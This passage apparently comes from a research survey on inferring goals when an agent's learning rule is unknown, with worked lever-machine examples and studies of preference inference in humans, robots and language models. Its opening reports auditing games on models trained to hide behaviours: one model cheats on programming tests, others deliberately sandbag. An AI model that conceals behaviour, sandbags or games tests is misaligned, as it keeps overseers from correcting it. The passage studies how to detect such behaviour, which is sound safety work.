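| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
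| Many answers that the investigator starts and the model finishes | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated auditor, Petri | 30.9% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools uses the network's internals. They worked well only when a second model wrote a varied set of prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the tools did no better than chat. The honesty tool did harm because it often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

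Tools that read or change activations helped with some models. The easiest models to audit had learned a behaviour from documents describing it, and had then been trained to imitate answers that did not confess to it. On these models, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. The tools made almost no difference when the model had learned the behaviour from example conversations, and made the results slightly worse when researchers had also penalised it for confessing.

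In one case, activations helped the investigator choose what to ask. With chat alone, it detected scepticism about AI regulation in one run out of 16. With a sparse autoencoder, which revealed features related to regulation and criticism of government, it asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8 runs. Having the model complete answers, however, worked in 15. In another case, the autoencoder revealed features related to programming contests in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the investigator still failed to guess the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable investigators may make better use of such evidence.

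The audits still depend on assumptions about training. Continuing plain text was most effective, at over 80%, on models that had learned from documents, probably because it led them to reproduce something like those documents. Another model praised everything Anthropic's researchers showed it. When it had to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users from Anthropic, like those in its training examples. In both cases the tool recovered traces of the training data, and the investigator had to infer the behaviour from them. If a model's goal emerged gradually from long and varied training, there might be no such traces to recover.

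The investigator also knew there was something to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a harder game in which a team had to work out which of ten models were deliberately performing below their ability. Several methods based on internals looked promising, but the researchers explored them only after learning the answers. They warn that these results aren't strong evidence that the methods would have worked during the game.

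### What the observer still has to assume

Suppose a network playing the lever machine gets an apple from lever A, and the observer finds an activation that falls. When he lowers the activation himself, the network becomes less likely to pull A. If the network learns by revising estimates, as the newcomer did, the activation may be its estimate for lever A, which fell because the apple was disappointing. If the network seeks variety, the fall may mean that it has had enough for now, in which case it liked the apple. In either case the network would switch levers with a probability of about 0.7, so the intervention alone hardly distinguishes the two explanations.

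Restarting the network lets the observer tell a newcomer who dislikes apples from a variety-seeker. After a banana and then an apple from lever A, the newcomer pulls A again with probability 0.38. After two apples, the probability is 0.18. The variety-seeker responds only to the last fruit, so its probability is 0.30 in both cases. The observer must be able to return the learner to its starting point for this test, but he doesn't need its activations.

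Activations are more useful for finding out what a learner believed before the observer started watching. The observer couldn't tell from behaviour whether a learner was receiving shaping rewards or had started from different estimates. If he can locate the estimates in the network and confirm that they affect its choices, he can read them before the first reward arrives. He could check in the same way whether a network that sets off for a closed café believes the café is open. In both cases he must first find the right activations, normally by training a probe on situations where he already knows what the network believes.

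No measurement can rule out the reversed goal, because reversing the planner and the reward function together changes neither the activations nor the effect of any intervention. An observer can interpret an activation as representing how good a lever is, rather than how bad, only by assuming that the network tends to choose the option it represents as better.

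## Averaging over candidate learning rules

An observer who can't tell which learning rule an agent follows doesn't have to choose one. He can list several rules, give each a prior probability, and weigh them by Bayes' rule along with the candidate goals. Let L stand for a complete account of how the agent chooses and learns, and D for everything the observer has seen. Then

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × Σ_L P(L) × P(D | R, L)

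where ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be divided by its total over all goals. Each P(D | R, L) comes from the procedure of Giles and Chan, with one simulated learner for every combination of goal and rule instead of one for every goal. The formula assumes that people with different goals are equally likely to follow each rule. If they aren't, P(L | R) takes the place of P(L).

### The two pulls again

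The person at the lever machine pulled lever A, got an apple and then pulled lever B. The probability that she dislikes apples was 0.50 if she knew the odds, 0.73 if she was a newcomer learning from zero and 0.36 if she seeks variety. An observer who gives each rule a weight of one third finds

- if she likes apples: (0.076 + 0.134 + 0.350) / 3 = 0.187
- if she dislikes them: (0.076 + 0.366 + 0.200) / 3 = 0.214

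and the probability that she dislikes apples is 0.214 / (0.187 + 0.214), or 0.53.

Her pulls also change the weights of the rules. The fixed policy's weight falls from 33% to 13%, because someone who knows the odds rarely tries both levers. The weight of the newcomer's rule rises to 42% and that of variety-seeking to 46%.

The answer of 0.53 depends on the equal starting weights. If the observer had thought variety-seeking more than 1.54 times as likely as the newcomer's rule, he would have concluded that she probably likes apples. An assistant that pulled lever B for her because of the 0.53 estimate would earn her an average of 0.04 per pull, compared with 0.6 if it knew her taste, so it could gain more by watching her for longer.

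### What more data can do

Suppose she likes apples and seeks variety. The observer watches her pull twice on each of many unfamiliar machines. On each machine, one lever mostly gives apples and the other mostly gives bananas. Her first pull is random, so about half the machines give her an apple first. She switches levers 70% of the time after an apple and 40% of the time after a banana.

If the observer's list of learning rules includes variety-seeking, he will find her goal. The closest rival explanation is a newcomer who dislikes apples, who would switch 73% of the time after an apple and 27% after a banana. The log odds in favor of the correct explanation grow by an average of about 0.021 per machine, the KL divergence between the two explanations' predictions. The odds therefore reach twenty to one after about 140 machines. The prior weights affect how long this takes but not which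 goal he eventually infers, as long as he gave the right combination some weight.

More data can't help if two combinations of goal and rule predict exactly the same behaviour. Their relative odds always remain

P(R₁) P(L₁) / [ P(R₂) P(L₂) ]

which the observer chose before he saw anything. In the psychologists' experiments, a player who tends to repeat her choices could be indistinguishable from one who values a win at 1.4 and a loss at −0.6. An observer who starts out thinking the first explanation four times as likely will still think so after a million choices.

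The same problem arises if the observer adds a reversed version of each of the three rules. Under a reversed rule, she behaves with one taste as she would with the opposite taste under the original. If he gives each reversed rule the same weight as its original, the probability that she dislikes apples is 0.50 whatever she does.

An observer can let reversed rules in without noticing. *Agents and Devices* (2018) describes a way to calculate the probability that a system is acting on some goal, by averaging over both goals and error rates. The agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε, and the average over all values of ε has a simple formula. Now suppose there are only two actions and the observer treats every ε from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If someone pulls lever A nine times out of ten, the average probability of her pulls is

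- if she likes apples: ∫ (1 − ε)⁹ ε dε = 1/110
- if she dislikes them: ∫ (1 − ε) ε⁹ dε = 1/110

An apple lover who errs 10% of the time acts just like someone with the opposite taste who errs 90% of the time, so the observer has to give low error rates more weight than high ones.

Third, the true rule may be missing from the list. The posterior then settles on whichever combination has the smallest average KL divergence from the true behaviour. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) traces this result to a 1966 paper by Berk. If the observer's list contains only the fixed policy and the newcomer's rule, the closest combination is the newcomer who dislikes apples. The log odds in favour of that wrong goal grow by 0.3 per machine on average, so after 40 machines the odds typically exceed 100,000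 to one.

By the time the observer becomes confident in the wrong goal, the agent has had a banana first at about 20 machines and switched at about 8 of them. The newcomer who dislikes apples would have switched at 5 or 6. A difference of that size is common by chance, so the observer could not notice that the rule fits badly until much later.

A longer list of candidate rules is less likely to omit the true rule, but it makes it more likely that two combinations of goal and rule predict the same behaviour. If the list contains every possible rule, the theorem of Armstrong and Mindermann applies, and the prior alone determines which goal the observer infers. The formula helps most when the observer can name a few rules that people plausibly follow and that make different predictions.

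The list of goals can be incomplete too. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) study people who choose between two ways of paying themselves and another player. If the total is fixed, a player who is well ahead and gives up one point helps the other player and also narrows the gap by two. An observer whose list includes a dislike of inequality but not altruism will therefore attribute all of that player's generosity to a dislike of inequality. Stanley and colleagues warn that such estimates can be "stable but conceptually misleading". They varied all the payoffs at random to separate the motives, and compared 526 forms of utility function.

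Common sense was an unreliable guide to the prior in the experiments. The choosers minded being ahead more than being behind, but people expected the opposite before seeing any choices.

### Tests that separate the rules

The observer can save time by arranging what happens before she makes a free choice. To compare a newcomer who dislikes apples with a variety-seeker who likes them, he needs on average about

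ln 20 / KL

tests to reach odds of twenty to one, where KL is the divergence between the two predictions. The table assumes that she starts each test at an unfamiliar machine and that all the fruit before her free choice comes from the same lever.

| What she gets first | Newcomer who dislikes apples switches | Variety-seeker who likes apples switches | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One apple | 73% | 70% | 1,250 |
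| One banana | 27% | 40% | 75 |
| Five apples | 87% | 70% | 29 |
| Five bananas | 13% | 40% | 13 |

One apple is a poor test because both explanations make her likely to switch. A banana is a better test because it disappoints the variety-seeker and pleases the newcomer. After five bananas, the newcomer's estimate for that lever has risen to almost 1, while the variety-seeker still responds only to the last fruit. A test is therefore good when the remaining explanations predict different behavior, even if it reveals little about taste under any single rule.

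An observer who can't run tests can look for decisions that are hard to make. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider a doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the cost of treating someone unnecessarily and 1 − c the cost of missing a heart attack. The doctor does best to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If she treats everyone with a probability of 10% or more, she regards a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If every diagnosis were certain, all doctors would make the same decisions, and nobody could infer c. When diagnoses are uncertain, the number of decisions an observer needs to find c to within ε grows in proportion to

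1 / (p_c × ε)

where p_c measures how common patients close to her threshold are.

Laidlaw and Russell also consider a doctor who ignores some of the information about her patients, when the observer doesn't know what she ignores. The observer then has to consider a family of decision rules, but they prove that he can still recover c exactly in the long run if the family meets a smoothness condition. The proof assumes that the doctor chooses the best rule available to her, given what she considers and what she values, so it excludes a doctor who systematically does the opposite of what she wants.

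### When a well-chosen test misleads

The observer uses the same list of rules to choose the test and to interpret the result. If the list is wrong, the test that looks most informative may mislead him the most.

Suppose the variety-seeker also forms habits. After a single fruit she behaves as before, but after five pulls of the same lever she switches only 20% of the time, whatever she got. The observer's list doesn't include habits, so he chooses the five-banana test. Her 20% is closer to the newcomer's 13% than to the variety-seeker's 40%, and after about 43 tests he puts the odds at twenty to one that she dislikes apples. The slower test with one banana would have given him the right answer.

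Sloman and colleagues studied this problem with simulated people choosing among gambles. Each question offered a chance to win one amount and otherwise lose another amount or nothing. The observer asked 100 questions from a pool of 200, selecting each one either at random or for the most expected information about the person's preferences. When the person followed expected utility theory, as the observer assumed, questions selected for information led to the right model faster than random ones. When the person followed prospect theory, which describes real choices better, they led to worse predictions than random ones. In general, this disadvantage was greater the further the observer's model was from the truth.

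The trouble can arise even when earlier answers don't mislead the observer. Sloman and colleagues also fitted straight lines to curved data, where the best questions don't depend on the answers. The chosen questions still did worse than random ones, because they covered an unrepresentative part of the range. Assuming ten times as much noise as there really was removed the disadvantage. In goal inference, that would mean assuming a lower β, so that no single choice counts for much, but the observer would then learn less from the same number of choices when his model is right.

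Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, explain when the choice of data makes a wrong model worse. Let f\* be the truth, f̄ the closest that any model on the list can get to it, and f̂ the model the observer ends up with. The average squared error of his predictions is

average of (f̄ − f\*)² + average of (f̂ − f̄)² + 2 × average of (f̄ − f\*)(f̂ − f̄)

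The first term comes from the gap in the list and the second from limited data. The third can be positive or negative. Suppose someone switches levers with probability 0.40 and the best model on the list predicts 0.30. If the observer's data lead him to predict 0.25, his squared error is 0.0225. If they lead him to predict 0.35, it is only 0.0025, because the error from limited data partly cancels the error from the gap in the list.

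Tang and colleagues propose choosing tests that are informative, resemble the situations in which the observer will use the model, and push his errors in opposite directions. In their experiments, this worked better than choosing tests for information alone, for resemblance alone, or for both. The third aim is hard to achieve because the observer doesn't know f\* and has to approximate its effect. All these results concern errors in predicted behaviour, which may be small even when the inferred goal is wrong, but they support including some ordinary situations among the tests designed to separate the rules.

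### Temptation or taste

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) applies the averaging formula to decision rules and beliefs. An observer watches someone walk through a small town to find lunch. The observer is uncertain about what she likes, which places she thinks are open, how noisily she chooses and whether she gives in to temptation.

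The model of temptation is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d steps away counts for

1 / (1 + kd)

of its value, with a larger k meaning more impatience. With k = 1 and d in days, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind. A *naive* planner doesn't foresee this, and a *sophisticated* one does.

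In one episode, she sets off along the shortest path to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she had only wanted a doughnut, she could have gone to a closer branch. Under the model, either she chooses very noisily or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, or she wouldn't have set off towards it, but not by enough to resist the shop. In another episode, she takes a longer way round to the café and avoids the shop. She may be sophisticated, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed.

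The observer then sees three episodes. She ends up at the doughnut shop in two and at the café in one. A model that leaves out temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. The averaging model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, and this probability rises if the observer's prior gives less weight to very noisy choices.

The walker was invented and had no true preference to recover, so Evans and colleagues compared the model with people's judgements. Of 50 people who saw the three episodes, 54% thought she preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this is hardly different from an even split. Other results support the model better. When people explained single episodes in their own words, their three most common kinds of explanation were also the model's top three.

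Both the people and the model favoured explanations involving preferences or false beliefs over temptation when they knew nothing else about her. The formula accounts for the model's choice. The weight that the data give a rule is

P(D | L) = Σ_R P(R) × P(D | R, L)

Temptation explains the detour only if the values of the café and the doughnuts are in a narrow range. Most candidate goals therefore make the detour unlikely under that rule, which lowers the rule's average likelihood. Averaging this way gives an observer some protection against rules that can explain any behavior with carefully chosen rewards.

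### A robot that works out how someone teaches

*Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2019) considers a robot that sorts screws into short and long. A person who knows the boundary points to one short screw each time. Some people pick a screw close to the boundary, from which the robot can learn a lot, and others pick any short screw at random. The robot doesn't know which kind of teacher it has.

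One study used simulations with 100,000 people to compare robots that always assume one kind of teacher with two robots that consider both kinds. One of the two averages over the kinds of teacher with fixed weights each time it chooses an action. The other, the joint robot, updates a joint belief about the boundary and the kind of teacher. The joint robot made the fewest mistakes over repeated interactions. When 90% of people pointed near the boundary but the robots started out believing both kinds were equally common, the robot with fixed weights did worse than one that always assumed the common kind. The joint robot recovered from the wrong prior and eventually did as well as a robot that knew each teacher's method.

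Keeping the weights on the rules fixed can lead the observer to the wrong goal, as well as slow him down. Suppose an observer at the lever machines gives the newcomer's rule and variety-seeking equal weight, and averages their predictions afresh for every choice. He expects someone who likes apples to switch 48% of the time after an apple and 57% after a banana. For someone who dislikes apples, he expects 57% and 48%. A variety-seeker who likes apples actually switches 70% and 40% of the time, so both rates are closer to those he expects from someone who dislikes apples. After about 60 machines, the odds are twenty to one for the wrong goal, even though the right rule is one of the two he considers. Because one person follows one rule throughout, the averaging formula has to use the probability of the whole record under each rule, and only then sum over the rules.

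In a larger simulation, people showed the robot what to do in every square of an 8-by-8 grid, and the robot had to infer a reward with 4, 8 or 16 features. The probability of each move was proportional to

exp( α × [ Q(s, a) + φ × (R(s′) − R(s)) ] )

Here α has the same role as β, s′ is the next square, and φ lies between −1 and 1. A person with a positive φ exaggerates by heading for nearby squares with high rewards, and one with a negative φ favours nearby squares with low rewards. In every setting, a robot that inferred both φ and the reward lost less reward than robots that assumed φ = −1 or φ = 1.

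That comparison favors averaging, because the fixed values it was tested against are the two extremes. Losey and O'Malley didn't include a robot that assumed φ = 0, which is ordinary Boltzmann choice. The simulation therefore shows that inferring the teaching strategy is better than assuming an extreme one, but it doesn't show how much inference improves on the usual method.

When people made few mistakes, the robot couldn't distinguish between positive values of φ, because those values produced similar demonstrations. It still inferred the rewards better than the robots that assumed an extreme value. An observer doesn't need to distinguish between two learning rules that predict the same behaviour if both lead it to infer the same goal.

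Losey and O'Malley also tested people who sometimes moved completely at random, which the robot's model didn't allow for. The robot's estimates of φ got worse, but it still lost only about as much reward as a robot that knew φ. This is encouraging for one kind of gap in the list of candidate rules. However, random moves don't point towards any particular goal, whereas in the lever example the behaviour produced by the missing rule looks exactly like the opposite taste.

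In the other half of their study, the robot knows the goal and the person is learning it. The robot reaches for a cup or a plate, and some people understand direct movements best while others need exaggerated ones. The robot keeps a belief over these two ways of learning and updates it as it sees what the person has understood. It starts with a slightly exaggerated movement, which works fairly well for both kinds of learner, and then adapts. Even with a wrong prior, after about five movements it taught as well as a robot that knew how the person learns. It can also choose movements that help it tell the two kinds of learner apart, by penalizing movements that leave it uncertain.

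### Language models in games and questionnaires

In October 2026, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, applied joint inference to three language models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The models played three games with a scripted partner. In one, contributions to a common pool cost the player money but raise the pair's total earnings. In another, the players contribute to prevent a possible loss, and in the third they draw on a shared resource that can collapse. The observer describes a model's preferences by the utility function

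U = θ_m × [ (1 − θ_a) X + θ_a Y ] − θ_eq × |X − Y| + θ_env × E

where X is the model's own money, Y its partner's, and E an environmental benefit. The altruism parameter θ_a is the partner's share of the weight on money. At 0 the model cares only about its own money, and at 0.5 it cares about both players' equally.

Five further parameters describe how the model chooses:

- β, the precision of Boltzmann choice
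- δ, the discount on later rounds
- ω, the probability of looking only one round ahead
- b, a bonus for repeating the last action
- ε, the probability of acting at random

The probability of an action is

(1 − ε) × [ (1 − ω) × p_full(a | s) + ω × p_one(a | s) ] + ε / |A|

Here p_full and p_one are the Boltzmann probabilities for a model that plans to the end and one that plans only one round ahead. Both include the repetition bonus. Abels and colleagues infer everything together and then average over the last five parameters to get the preferences.

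They also gave the models 15 sets of questionnaire choices, such as how to divide money with another person. When not told what to value, all three models gave the other person's money about as much weight as their own. In all three games, θ_a was close to zero. The environment also counted for less in the games than in the questionnaires.

Poor planning can't explain the whole difference. In the last round of a game, the models had nothing left to plan for, and they still earned more for themselves than their questionnaire answers predicted. But Abels and colleagues described each game in only one way, so the wording may have affected the result. Low altruism also doesn't always hurt the partner. A selfish player can benefit both players by preventing a shared loss or by leaving enough of the resource to keep its returns high.

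To compare the inferred preferences with known instructions, Abels and colleagues wrote 24 personas, such as one that cares only about the environment and one that wants others to be better off. The inferred weights broadly followed the instructions, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 across the three games, but there were large exceptions. The persona that cared only about the environment should have had an environmental weight of 1. Its inferred weight averaged 0.99 in the game about preventing a loss but 0.42 in the shared-resource game. The inference may have failed there, or the models may not have followed the instruction. The comparison doesn't show which, because the instructions aren't necessarily the models' goals.

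They then compared the full model with four simpler ones on scenarios that they had not used for fitting:

| Simpler model | Preferences | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| A | As instructed | Plans fully and almost never errs |
| B | As instructed | All five parameters fitted |
| C | As instructed | Plans fully, with β fitted |
| D | Fitted | Plans fully and almost never errs |

The full model generally predicted choices better than any of these. Its advantage over B suggests that the models' behaviour departed from the instructions in ways that imperfect choice alone doesn't explain. Its advantage over D shows that fitting preferences without allowing for error isn't enough.

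The comparison with D provides limited evidence about planning and repetition because D allows for almost no error. It sets β at 10,000, so an action worth only 0.01 less than the best one is about exp(−100) times as likely. Almost any larger allowance for error would improve on that. The standard method fits only the preferences and β, and none of the four models does this. The comparisons therefore don't show whether the other four parameters improve the predictions, or whether leaving them out would change the inferred preferences.

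A better prediction also wouldn't prove that the inferred preferences are right, as Shah and colleagues' experiments showed. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee a unique way to separate preferences from decision-making. A model may contribute little because it gives little weight to its partner's interests or because it fails to look ahead. When the choices fit both explanations, the result depends on the prior, which here favours models that plan fully and make few errors.

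Stronger evidence comes from a different game, where the fitted parameters in most cases predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as assuming that the model perfectly followed its instructions. But Abels and colleagues transferred the preferences and the five other parameters together, so stable habits of choice may explain some of the success.

### Few studies average over learning rules

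Those five parameters all belong to a decision rule. The language models started each game afresh, knew the rules and the partner's strategy, and played at most five rounds, so they had little to learn. Evans and colleagues let the walker update her beliefs, but always by Bayes' rule. Losey and O'Malley's robot weighed different ways of learning, but it already knew the goal.

The closest tool comes from psychology. *Hierarchical Bayesian inference for concurrent model fitting and comparison for group studies* (Piray, Dezfouli and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that fits several learning models to a group of people while estimating which model each person follows. When the method estimates a model's typical parameters, it gives more weight to people who probably follow that model. However, researchers often use the method to select a single model. For example, *Effects of methylphenidate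 on reinforcement learning depend on working memory capacity* reports fitting its models this way and then choosing the best one. These experiments also fix the value of the outcomes, so researchers don't have to infer the goal.

Studies that infer a learner's unknown goal usually assume either one learning rule at a time, as in the work of Giles and Chan and that of Sivakumar and colleagues, or a property that many rules share, as in the work of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. Petriconi and colleagues allow for learners close to a reference rule, but they recover beliefs instead of goals. Nisan and Noti average over possible values of a click, but not over learning rules.

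Part of the reason may be the amount of computation required. With the 25 candidate reward functions of Giles and Chan's grid, three kinds of learner, five step sizes and five values of β, the observer would need 1,875 simulated learners instead of 25, and each would have to learn from the whole record. He would also have to justify the prior weights. If he instead guarded against the worst rule on the list, he would not need the weights, but he would be more cautious and no better protected against a rule he had left out.

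The list of candidate rules might not need closely spaced values of λ, since a moderately wrong λ did little harm in Giles and Chan's experiments. Including rules for agents that repeat past choices and agents that seek variety may matter more than adding settings of the same rule. Nobody appears to have tested this with an observer who knows neither the goal nor the learning rule and averages over a list that omits the true rule.
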